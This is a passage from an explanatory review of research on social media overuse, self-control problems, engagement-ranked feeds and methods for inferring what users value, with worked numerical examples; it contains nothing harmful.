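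The payment shows how strongly people respond to a price. A price of $2.50 an hour removed 56 minutes, so on a straight demand line it would take about $2.68 an hour to remove a full hour. The limits removed 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation and nothing else, temptation must be as strong as the price that would have had the same effect:

$$\gamma = 2.68\times\frac{24.3}{60}\approx \$1.09\text{ per hour}$$

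Habit then enlarges the long-run effect. The model treats habit as a stock that past use builds up, of which a fraction ρ carries over from one three-week period to the next. A second number, λ, gives the amount by which each unit of the stock raises use. The slow fading of the payment's effect implies that ρ is about 0.30 and λ about 1.15. Without temptation, people would use the apps less, their habit would weaken, and they would use them less again, until the reduction settled at

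$$\frac{24.3}{1-\lambda\rho/(1-\rho)}\approx 48\text{ minutes a day}$$

This is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes, and it is the basis for the claim that self-control problems cause nearly a third of social media use.

About half of that figure comes from observation and half from the model of habit. The model also implies that the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that motivation may have faded or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. The safest reading is that people given a good tool cut their use by about a sixth, and that self-control problems could plausibly account for twice that share in the long run.

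The true figure could also be larger. Participants could often postpone a limit once they reached it, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation. Most of the alternative calculations also give higher estimates, as does reweighting the sample to resemble American adults. The limits reduced use of the six apps, but participants spent about half of the time saved in other apps on the same phone, so total phone use fell by much less than 22 minutes.

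Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. In the initial survey, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones about the right amount.

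The experiment also gives evidence of how much foresight real users have, which mattered a lot in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Participants in the control group repeatedly predicted their use over the next three weeks, after being reminded of their recent average, and underestimated it by an average of only 6 minutes a day. By the model's estimates, they underestimated temptation by about a quarter. They are therefore much closer to the user who foresees her weakness than to the one who always expects to stop in time. However, they predicted only how many minutes they would spend, not how much a visit would be worth to them.

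People who knew they would later be paid to use less correctly expected the payment's effect to last. This gave them good reason to start cutting back early, but they barely did. Their response in the later part of the waiting period was about 12 per cent of what the model predicts for someone who fully plans ahead.

The evidence for self-control problems is strong because people restricted their own future choices, kept doing so for months and gave up money for the chance, which is more convincing than complaints in a survey. The exact size of these problems is less certain. Participants were volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, which Allcott and colleagues think increased the effect. Demand for such tools looks much weaker outside an experiment, since only about 5 per cent of people at the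 initial survey already used an app to limit their phone use. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-video feeds.

### Does ranking by engagement make it worse?

Neither the rental study nor the phone experiment varied how a system ranked content. In the rental study, Quickflix's customers wrote their own lists. In the phone experiment, the limits that people set would have cut 20 minutes a day from Facebook, 10 from web browsers, 8 from YouTube and 6 from Instagram. A browser can open a ranked feed but is not one itself, yet people wanted to restrict browsers slightly more than YouTube. People can have self-control problems without an engagement-ranked feed, although such a feed could make those problems worse.

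The most detailed evidence on what engagement ranking selects comes from an audit of Twitter (now X), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The study recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. This comparison controls for whom people follow, which earlier studies of emotional content often did not.

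The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They also made readers angrier (0.27) and worsened their opinion of their political opponents (0.17). Readers felt slightly happier as well.

Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter experiments which found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore increased use while showing people barely more of what they said they wanted, and less of it in politics, as one would expect from a system that learns from impulsive reactions.

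But the audit measured people's opinions of tweets, not how much time they wished they had spent elsewhere. Someone may dislike a few angry posts and still be content with a session that lasted longer because of the ranking. The researchers also captured each feed at only one moment and had participants assess tweets they might normally have scrolled past. Over the years, the algorithm's suggestions may have influenced whom people followed, which would make the chronological feed a less independent baseline.

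In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed by scoring roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, according to whether the user wanted to see more like them, and keeping the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than the engagement-ranked feed, but about as much towards opponents.

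People may therefore favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2023), in which ranking by stated preference showed users less from people of their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving readers more content from their own side. Their rankings had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the results don't show what a platform could do with all its posts.

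Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19, and compared the posts in their algorithmic and "Following" feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with. The audit supports the earlier finding that engagement ranking departs from what people say they care about, using a different measure three years later. It less clearly supports a finding about self-control, because people may reasonably choose to read posts that offend their values, for example to learn what their opponents think.

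Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment that changed what participants saw, comparing an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The diversified extremity feed ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive conversation more likely. It reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment of the platform. This extends the Twitter audit by suggesting that a feed can drop much of its most hostile material without users missing it. The weekly surveys covered online dialogue, partisan animosity and the experience of using the platform, but not whether people stayed longer than they had intended.

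Effects on lasting attitudes look weaker than effects on immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023), which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured from two weeks to three months after the experiment began. A reader can feel worse about opponents right after reading an angry tweet and return to her usual opinion within days. Neither study rules out slower changes, such as writers learning to produce what the algorithm rewards.

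Engagement ranking therefore seems to increase use and to select some content that people do not endorse, but evidence that people do not want the additional time is missing. Researchers could test this directly by assigning people to different rankings, offering all of them the time limits from the phone experiment, and checking whether those with the engagement-ranked feed set tighter limits.

### Regretted use can still be worth it

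Even if engagement ranking increases overuse, users would not necessarily be better off without the platform, because the minutes they regret tend to be the least valuable ones.

The phone experiment's estimates imply that, by a participant's own earlier judgement, the last minute of her daily use has a negative value, at a rate of about −$1.09 an hour. Each earlier minute is worth a little more, and the value reaches zero about 24 minutes from the end. The total loss over those 24 minutes is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limits. If the same straight demand line continued back to the first minute of use, far beyond the range the experiment tested, the other 129 minutes would be worth about $6 a day, and the loss from overuse would cancel out less than 4 per cent of that value.

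Allcott and colleagues estimate in a 2026 brief that Americans lose about $20.3 billion a year to self-control problems. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms each provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The surplus estimates are imperfect because they rely on how much money people say or show they would accept to go without a platform. A heavy user may ask for a high price partly because of habit, or because all her friends are there. Allcott and colleagues also could not determine from their experiment whether a built-up habit directly makes people better or worse off, so they do not claim to have measured the full effect on welfare.

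Still, some people do regret how much they watch. Qualitative studies cited by Anwar and colleagues describe YouTube users who felt "sucked down a rabbit hole" and watched many videos they considered mediocre. These users wished they had stopped sooner, but they may still have been glad they watched for a while.

Personalised ranking can also create value by helping people find things. Donnelly and colleagues estimated the consumer surplus from personalised rankings in a large field experiment. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) reports that the gains over showing everyone the same bestseller order were substantial but uneven across users. The unevenness fits the model of Besbes and colleagues, in which niche enthusiasts gain the most.

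This is good evidence against treating personalisation as harmful in itself. It does not contradict the Twitter audit, which compared personalisation with a chronological feed rather than with a bestseller list that ignores individual taste. A chronological feed already reflects each user's choice of whom to follow, so an algorithm has less to add. Estimates of consumer surplus usually rely on revealed preference, so a regretted purchase would count as a benefit.

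### What happens to wellbeing when people use less

Trials that restrict use give the most direct evidence on wellbeing. The table shows changes in self-reported wellbeing indices, in standard deviations. The first two rows come from the phone experiment. The last two come from earlier and later trials in which people deactivated their accounts, as reported in the brief by Allcott and colleagues.

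| Intervention | Period of reduced use | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for using six apps less | 3 weeks | +0.09 |
| Optional time limits | up to 6 weeks | +0.04, not statistically significant |
| Facebook deactivation (2020 study) | 4 weeks | +0.09 |
| Facebook or Instagram deactivation (2025 study) | 5 additional weeks | about +0.05 |

An increase of 0.09 would move the median person to roughly the 54th percentile, and an increase of 0.05 to the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues note that 0.09 is still 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help or group training, for an intervention that costs little. The 2025 effect is in the same direction as the earlier ones but about half the size of the 2020 effect. The two trials used related but different indices, and the 2025 trial included Instagram, so the effect may not have shrunk.

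In the phone experiment, the gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Correcting for testing several outcomes at once also weakens the evidence for the payment's overall effect, raising its *p*-value from 0.026 to 0.09. Participants necessarily knew which treatment they were receiving, and those in the payment group may have felt slightly better because they were earning money.

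Both treatments more clearly reduced signs of compulsive use. People reported less mindless scrolling, less sleep lost to their phones and less trouble putting them down. On an index combining these reports with wellbeing and the gap between actual and ideal use, the effects were two to three times as large for people who started with above-average signs of addiction or a stronger wish to cut back. A small average effect can therefore mean a worthwhile improvement for a minority and almost none for everyone else.

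None of these trials isolates the harm done by unwanted use. Deactivating an account removes messages from friends as well as late-night scrolling. The payment also led people to give up more than twice as much time as the limits did, including some that, by the model's estimate, they would have preferred to keep. The evidence that overuse lowers wellbeing is therefore weaker than the evidence that overuse exists, and it covers weeks rather than years. It also comes from individuals who cut back while most of their friends did not. If one person's use encourages other people's, as Allcott and colleagues think possible, the effect could be quite different when a whole group of friends cuts back together.

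## How can a system tell a bias from a preference?

An enforced break helps one user and wastes another's time, so a platform that wants to pick the right remedy has to know why a session was long. Session length alone may not reveal this. Take two feeds in the two-self model of Kleinberg and colleagues, with an outside option *W* worth 1 per item:

| | Item value *v* | Span *q* | Moreishness *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Utility |
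|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Feed B | 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Sessions average 11 items with both feeds. After the first item, a session consists of a run of wanted items, which continues each time with probability *q*, and then a run of unwanted ones, which continues with probability *p*. Swapping the two values, 0.9 and 0.5, swaps the typical lengths of the two runs but doesn't change how their total is distributed. Each session length is therefore as common with one feed as with the other, and a platform could not tell from session lengths which feed it was running, however many sessions it logged.

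When a bias and a preference predict exactly the same data, no amount of that data can show which one explains a person's behaviour. This is called a failure of identifiability, and only a different kind of data or an extra assumption can resolve it.

A visit is worth 20 − 11*W* with Feed A and 12 − 11*W* with Feed B. If the user's alternatives improve, she gives up Feed B once *W* passes 1.09, but keeps visiting Feed A until *W* passes 1.82. A platform could therefore tell the feeds apart by tracking visits when her alternatives improve, such as during a spell of good weather, if it had some idea of how much the weather was worth to her.

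### What actions alone cannot reveal

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for users who learn from experience. In recommendation terms, a user repeatedly picks one of several channels. Each channel produces good videos at a fixed rate, which she doesn't know. Before each pick, she draws a plausible rate for each channel from her current beliefs, then picks the channel with the highest one, a rule called Thompson sampling. An observer sees her picks, but not how good the videos were or how she experienced them.

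Suppose the user misreads her experiences at fixed rates, which the researchers call a static bias. She registers a good video as good with probability *a*, and a bad one as good with probability *b*. A channel whose videos are good with probability μ then looks to her like a channel with a rate of

$$\nu = a\mu + b(1-\mu)$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, channels that are good 40 and 60 per cent of the time look to the biased user as if they were good 70 and 80 per cent of the time. If an unbiased user has channels that really are good 70 and 80 per cent of the time, starts with the same beliefs and chooses by the same rule, she is exactly as likely as the biased user to make any given sequence of picks. No test based on picks alone can therefore reliably do better than chance, however long it runs. In simulations, the classifiers that Biechy and colleagues tried on up to 800 picks were right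 50 per cent of the time.

The proof holds only if the observer doesn't know the true outcomes. An observer who knew how good each video really was could tell the two users apart, and one did in a simulation. Platforms mostly don't know this, because "good" here means good for the particular user.

The formula can also be written as *b* + (*a* − *b*)μ, so as long as *a* is larger than *b*, the biased user still favours the best channel. A platform that only had to rank the channels could therefore ignore her bias, but it would misjudge whether any of them was worth her evening. A book that she enjoys 70 per cent of the time, and judges accurately, should beat a channel that is 60 per cent good, but it loses if her bias makes that channel look 80 per cent good.

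In the paper's account of confirmation bias, the more highly a user already thinks of a channel, the more she discounts its bad videos, so she can settle permanently on an inferior channel. After 1,000 rounds of a simulation with four options, the biased user's loss relative to always choosing the best option was 17 times that of an unbiased user.

An observer can test for confirmation bias by making a channel fail several times in a row and watching what the user does next. An unbiased user learns from the failures and leaves, while a user with confirmation bias explains them away and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user starts with a high enough opinion of the channel, a finite run of failures separates the two types as reliably as the observer likes. The formal guarantee allows for 260 rounds, but in their simulations good separation took 16 when the observer could force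 the picks and 27 when it had to wait for the user to choose the channel.

Intervention does not solve the problem of static bias, however, because the two theorems concern different biases. If a user with a static bias never mistakes bad for good (*b* = 0), she sees a forced failure as anyone else would, so the observer learns nothing from it. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work when *b* is above zero, and whether passive observation could identify confirmation bias. If it could, forced failures would be unnecessary in the one case where they are known to work.

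Nobody should run this test on real viewers. The researchers think that 16 failures in a row would drive people away, and that fabricated outcomes should be prohibited. The test could also wrongly identify a viewer as biased, since someone with years of good experience of a channel may be right to sit through a bad month.

A platform has gentler ways to intervene. To detect present bias, it can ask the user the same question a day ahead and again at midnight, and look for reversals. If it also knows what the videos are worth to her, it can calculate β by dividing the lowest value she accepts at midnight by the lowest she accepts a day ahead. For the late-night viewer described earlier, this is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. The method assumes that nothing else changed between the two questions, a difficulty the DVD study also faced with renters who were waiting for the right mood. Offering voluntary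 time limits, as Allcott and colleagues did, is another honest intervention.

### A known bias can be informative

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the system knows the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and calculated what an ideal observer would learn about their goals. They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the best action as the one with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value, and changed one part of it at a time. For example, shortening the horizon produces a myopic person, and inflating the chances of good outcomes produces an optimist. When the observer knew the bias, it could learn more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one for seven of the eight kinds, at least at some strengths of the bias.

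A bias can reveal a preference that rational behaviour would hide, because a rational person may do the same thing whatever her preferences. In one example, a rational driver stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed, because overtaking would gain her nothing in the end. A myopic driver pulls out only if she likes speed, so her choice shows whether she does.

Random errors can be informative in a similar way. Suppose a viewer's chance of picking one video over another depends on the difference in their value to her, following the standard formula for noisy choice (the Boltzmann model). If one video is better by 1 unit, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 3 units, 95 per cent of the time. A perfectly rational viewer would pick it every time in both cases, so her clicks would show which video she prefers but not how strongly. The strength of preference is also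 what was missing for the niche enthusiasts described by Besbes and colleagues.

But the observer has to know how noisy the viewer's choices are, because a 73 per cent share also fits a viewer with a gap of 2 units and twice as much noise. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its estimates could end up worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias but only roughly the right strength still did better than one that assumed she was rational but noisy.

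Chan and colleagues give the observer the correct model of the bias, while Biechy and colleagues ask whether the observer could have inferred that model from behaviour. Together, their findings imply that anyone building a real system has to learn about the bias from something other than choices. The practical methods all do this by finding a signal that the bias is supposed to distort less than it distorts choices, or differently.

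### Choices compared with ratings

Anwar and colleagues rely on the difference between choosing and rating. In their model, each item has an enrichment *u*, its value for the user, and a temptation *v*, its pull on her choice apart from that value. (This *v* is not the item value of the two-self model.) Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it, but with different weights:

$$\text{choice score}=\lambda_C\,u+(1-\lambda_C)\,v$$

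$$\text{rating score}=\lambda_F\,u+(1-\lambda_F)\,v$$

The central assumption is that every user gives enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing (λ<sub>F</sub> > λ<sub>C</sub>), because rating involves more reflection. Temptation may still influence ratings.

Suppose λ<sub>C</sub> is 0.4 and λ<sub>F</sub> is 0.8, and an item has a choice score of 5.4 and a rating score of 5.8. Then

$$0.4u+0.6v=5.4,\qquad 0.8u+0.2v=5.8$$

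Multiplying the rating equation by 3 and subtracting the choice equation gives 2*u* = 12. Enrichment is therefore 6, and temptation is 5.

A platform that assumes ratings measure only enrichment can rank items in the wrong order. With the weights above, a lurid clip with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9 gets a rating score of 3.4, while a documentary with an enrichment of 3.2 and a temptation of 2 gets 2.96. The clip ranks higher even though the documentary is worth more to the user.

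Even correct weights help little if they lie close together. The general solution is

$$u=\frac{(1-\lambda_C)\,\text{rating score}-(1-\lambda_F)\,\text{choice score}}{\lambda_F-\lambda_C}$$

so a small gap between the weights magnifies any error in the scores. If the rating score is off by 0.5, the estimate of enrichment is off by 0.75 when λ<sub>F</sub> is 0.8, and by 3 when λ<sub>F</sub> is 0.5. If people rated exactly as they chose, the two equations would contain the same information and the method would stop working.

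A platform doesn't know the weights and can't work them out from one item. The scores 5.4 and 5.8 fit equally well with weights of 0 and 1, in which case enrichment is 5.8 and temptation is 5.4. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate everything together across many users and items, assuming that a few numbers can describe each user and each item. Their algorithm searches for values that reproduce the observed ratings and give the chosen option a higher choice score than the options the user rejected. It must also allow for choices the platform can't observe. The researchers assume that the appeal of outside options follows a bell curve, whose centre and width the algorithm estimates. They also assume that the platform can use brief surveys to learn how enriching those options are on average.

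The evidence that this works comes from simulations. In one, 1,000 artificial users with typical weights of about 0.25 for choosing and 0.75 for rating picked among 250 items. A recommender that used the estimated values gave these users more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings did. Another test used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. The collection doesn't record which films people were offered and passed over, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They also assumed that the ratings contained no temptation, reasoning that people use the site mainly to rate films. The test therefore does not measure how much temptation affects real ratings, which is what a platform would most need to find out.

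Missing ratings are a further problem. In the model, people rate only what they have consumed, so they rarely rate enriching items that don't tempt them much, and the system will have the least data on the items it is meant to promote.

### Return visits as a sign of value

Someone may scroll past midnight on impulse and still decide the next morning whether the app is worth opening again. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, try to infer a user's utility from when she returns. They treat her visits as a Hawkes process, or self-exciting process, in which every event makes further events more likely for a while, as earthquakes do with aftershocks. Her rate of visiting at time *t* is

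$$\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha_1k_1e^{-k_1(t-t')}+\alpha_2k_2e^{-k_2(t-t')}\right]$$

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit regardless of past visits, and the sum runs over her past visits at times *t′*. A session triggers α<sub>1</sub> further visits on average through system 1 and α<sub>2</sub> through system 2. These numbers depend on how well the session's content matches two profiles of the user, one for moreishness and one for utility. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> determine how fast each effect fades, and the researchers assume the system 1 effect fades faster.

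In most of the simulations, *k*<sub>1</sub> is 4 and *k*<sub>2</sub> is 1. If the unit of time is a day, then a day after a session only 2 per cent of its system 1 effect remains, compared with 37 per cent of its system 2 effect. Returns soon after a session therefore reflect both effects, while later returns mostly reflect utility. The system will rank skiing lessons above celebrity gossip for a user if the gossip brings her back only within the first few hours but the lessons bring her back over several days.

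Agarwal and colleagues prove that data on visits can identify both profiles under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different speeds. The system must already have a numerical description of each item, and the sessions must vary enough to cover every dimension of taste. For at least one period, the feed must stay the same whenever the user arrives. What she sees must not depend on when she visited before. Many real feeds probably break this last condition, for instance by showing different content to someone who has been away for a week than to someone who left an hour ago.

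The theorem identifies a fast effect and a slow one, but it is an assumption that the slow effect is utility. Habit is the obvious counterexample. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can last for weeks, so a session that strengthens a habit could raise visits for just as long, and the model would count those visits as utility. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive use. They expect the method to generally point in the right direction because other research has found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention.

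Cunningham observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently show substantially higher long-run retention than people with chronological feeds. This may mean that engagement is a better guide to value than its critics believe, or that retention is a worse guide than it seems. Data on visits cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The method also needs a lot of data. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on synthetic visits generated by their own model. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of the user's profiles were very poor. They improved as the speeds moved apart, and levelled off at *k*<sub>1</sub> = 4. The test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling people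 who behave alike, but people with similar visiting patterns may differ in the respect that matters, as the users of Feed A and Feed B do.

A return to a particular item may be better evidence of a preference than a return to the app. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) examines users who go back to content they had saved. These users have chosen the item twice, first to save it and later to open it, and most impulses don't last that long. Opening a saved item correlated more strongly with changes in activity over a month than scrolling past it on the user's own profile did. But activity is a form of engagement, so this correlation cannot show that the revisits were worth the time.

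### An anchor for value

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and infers it from users' actions on Twitter. Users could press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and the researchers assume that nobody presses it on something they value. They use this button as an anchor to work out what every other action implies about value.

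In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose people press the button on 10 per cent of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 4 per cent of the ones they click, then 40 per cent of clicked notifications had no value to them and 60 per cent did. If they press it on only 1 per cent of the ones they reply to, then 90 per cent of those had value. Even though people seldom press the button, the system can use it to estimate how often a click, a reply or any other action reflects value, so engineers don't have to choose the weights by hand.

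The calculation goes wrong if clicking changes how readily people press the button. On Twitter, users could reject a notification without opening it, but they were more likely to reject it after opening it, probably because they first needed to find out what it was. Suppose that after clicking, they reject 20 per cent of worthless notifications rather than 10 per cent. If they reject 4 per cent of all the notifications they click, then 20 per cent of those were worthless and 80 per cent had value.

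Milli, Belli and Hardt handle this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Their method needs three assumptions about the anchor. First, whatever else a user has done, her chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the item. Second, pressing it must not cause any of the other recorded actions. Third, a press must be equally strong evidence that she values the item or doesn't, whether or not she opened the notification first.

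They fitted the network to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. The table shows the probability that a user values a notification, given one action, under three versions of the model. The starting probability is 0.5, so a lower figure means the action counts as evidence that the user does not value the notification.

| Action | All actions treated as independent, given value | Network without a link from opening to rejecting | Full network |
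|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Follow a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

All three versions use the same data and the same anchor. Leaving out one fact, that people look before they reject, makes watching a video count as evidence against its value instead of for it. The zeros are negative probabilities that the researchers rounded up, and the negative values are a sign that the assumption of independence was false.

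The full network gives plausible answers, but the researchers also used plausibility to judge it, adding the missing link after they saw that the earlier answers made little sense. Some of the inputs are also guesses. To estimate how common clicks and opens are among valued notifications, they compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They advise using this heuristic with care, because an algorithm trained on clicks might raise clicks without raising value. They suggest users' survey answers as a further check, but do not carry it out.

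For cognitive biases, the main weakness is that a user who is hooked doesn't press the button. When a user opens a notification from her home screen and then stays in the app for a long time, the full network estimates the probability of value at 0.906. A notification that set off an hour of unwanted scrolling would be recorded the same way. Milli, Belli and Hardt say explicitly that the choice of anchor determines what "value" means, and with their anchor it means something close to "not rejected". If people pressed it, an "I wish I had stopped sooner" button would measure something closer to utility in the two-self model.

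Positive anchors can be ambiguous too. Marking a tweet as a favourite looks like approval, but people also do it to bookmark the tweet or politely end a conversation. Actions that look impulsive can also be deliberate. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to their feeds, participants described 58 occasions when they had deliberately used ordinary behaviour to signal to the algorithm, 44 of them to customise the feed. A click can therefore be a system 1 impulse or a system 2 attempt to train the recommender, and the log records both in the same way.

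### Asking people

The simplest way to find out whether someone wanted an item is to ask. Suppose a platform interrupts sessions at random items and asks, "Did you still want to be watching?" In the two-self model, users of Feed A would say yes about 91 per cent of the time and users of Feed B about 18 per cent. A few answers would be enough to tell the feeds apart, which session lengths alone could not do, however many were collected. Combined with the average session length, the answers also give span and moreishness. With 11 items per session and 91 per cent of them wanted, there are 10 wanted items and 1 unwanted, so *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5. Estimating item value would require another question, about what else the user could have done with the time.

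Platforms can't survey every user about every item, so they ask a sample of users about particular items, train a model to predict the answers from behaviour and content, and use the predicted answers to help rank every user's feed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats this as a reasonable alternative where users have not stated their preferences, because it is based on what at least some users have said. It adds that the accounts a person chooses to follow can also indicate long-term preference.

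Such signals appear to help in practice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a workshop of experts from companies and universities, finds strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, and concludes that item-level surveys and measures of quality can raise it further. One such measure is "diverse engagement", which roughly means that an item appeals to people who differ from one another. If this is right, a platform may be able to use survey answers without losing users, at least at first. But the finding is about retention, so it doesn't answer the question about habit.

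People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people watch a clip, and 400 are glad they did while 600 regret it. If a fifth of the glad viewers answer a survey but only a twentieth of the others do, the platform receives 80 favourable answers and 30 unfavourable ones. It concludes that 73 per cent of viewers were glad, when the true figure is 40 per cent. Surveying a random sample does not remove this error, because users still decide whether to reply, and a model trained on the replies will repeat the error in its predictions for everyone else.

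It is also hard to choose when to ask users. A question straight after a clip relies little on memory, but the user may still be thinking with system 1. By the next day she has had time to reflect, but the peak-end rule may have distorted her memory. Ratings of single clips, even when averaged, also can't show that a user regrets how many she watched. She may have enjoyed each of 40 clips and still wish that she had watched 20.

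POPROX, a platform for research on news recommendation, asks readers sometimes about one newsletter and sometimes about the whole week. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes a short weekly survey that rotates through its topics every five weeks. To keep it short, the team measures each topic with one question from a longer, tested questionnaire. The team is still investigating whether it needs to pay readers to answer, and notes that most commercial research on getting customers to respond is unpublished.

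Surveys are also not very sensitive to whether a better estimate of value has helped users. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, changes to ranking can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom by enough to move broad measures such as satisfaction or wellbeing. A platform that had correctly separated enrichment from temptation might therefore see no change in the outcomes it most wanted to improve. Questions about single items would probably respond sooner, but they would not be an independent test of a system trained to predict their answers.

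## What should a system recommend to a user it knows to be biased?

Even if a platform has worked out how enriching and how tempting each item is for a user, it can't just recommend the most enriching one, because she may not choose it. Her choice can depend on what else is available. The researcher who had returned *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

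### Enrichment that the user consumes

Anwar and colleagues propose that a system should maximise the enrichment of whatever the user ends up choosing, on the platform or off it:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(i^{*}_{t})\right]$$

Here *i*\*<sub>t</sub> is her choice in round *t*, and *u* is its enrichment. From the recommended items and one outside option, she picks the one with the highest choice score, which is her weighted mix of enrichment and temptation. The total includes enrichment from the outside option, so an hour of study counts in the same way as a documentary on the platform.

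Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 when choosing, and will scroll idly on her phone if she finds nothing better.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Enrichment she gets if the platform offers only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle scrolling (outside option) | 2 | 6 | 4.4 | – |
| Documentary A | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 2, because she scrolls instead |
| Good series B | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 6 |
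| Clip reel C | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 3 |

The platform should offer only the series, because if it also offers the clip reel, she takes the reel and gets 3. In this model, an extra recommendation can do unlimited harm, since she will choose a tempting enough item however low its value. In the usual user model, an extra recommendation can't hurt her because she can ignore it.

The example also shows why ratings can be a worse guide than clicks. If she gives enrichment a weight of 0.8 when rating, the documentary gets the highest rating score (7.4), followed by the series (5.8) and the reel (4.2). A system that ranks by ratings offers the documentary, but she scrolls instead and gets 2. A system that ranks by clicks offers the reel, and she gets 3. On a long flight, where the alternative might be staring at the seat in front (enrichment 1, temptation 2, score 1.6), she would choose the documentary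 and get 9.

### Why the best policy can be greedy

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model is "locally greedy". In each round, the system offers the item with the highest expected enrichment in that round alone, averaged over the outside options the user might have. Planning further ahead would not improve the result.

The proof first reduces every list to a single item. The user always takes the item with the highest choice score, so offering a list has the same effect as offering only that item. The proof then compares the greedy policy with one that starts with some other item. Moving that item to its place in the greedy order, or replacing it with a better one, never lowers the expected total.

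This order has an informal explanation. The user can consume each item only once, but an item she turns down tonight is just as good tomorrow. We can think of each item as a stack of tickets, one for each offer it takes to get her to accept it. All the tickets in a stack have the same expected value, whenever the system uses them. With *T* rounds to fill, the system should use the *T* most valuable tickets, which it does by always offering the best item available.

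This argument assumes that the user's tastes don't change. If watching one documentary made the next more appealing, or if a long series reduced her interest, today's offer would change the value of tomorrow's, and the greedy policy could fail. The theorem also assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option she has tonight.

Uncertainty about the outside option can change the answer by itself. For an item *i*, the expected enrichment is

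$$P(\text{she chooses }i)\,u(i)+\bigl(1-P(\text{she chooses }i)\bigr)\,\bar u_{\text{outside}}$$

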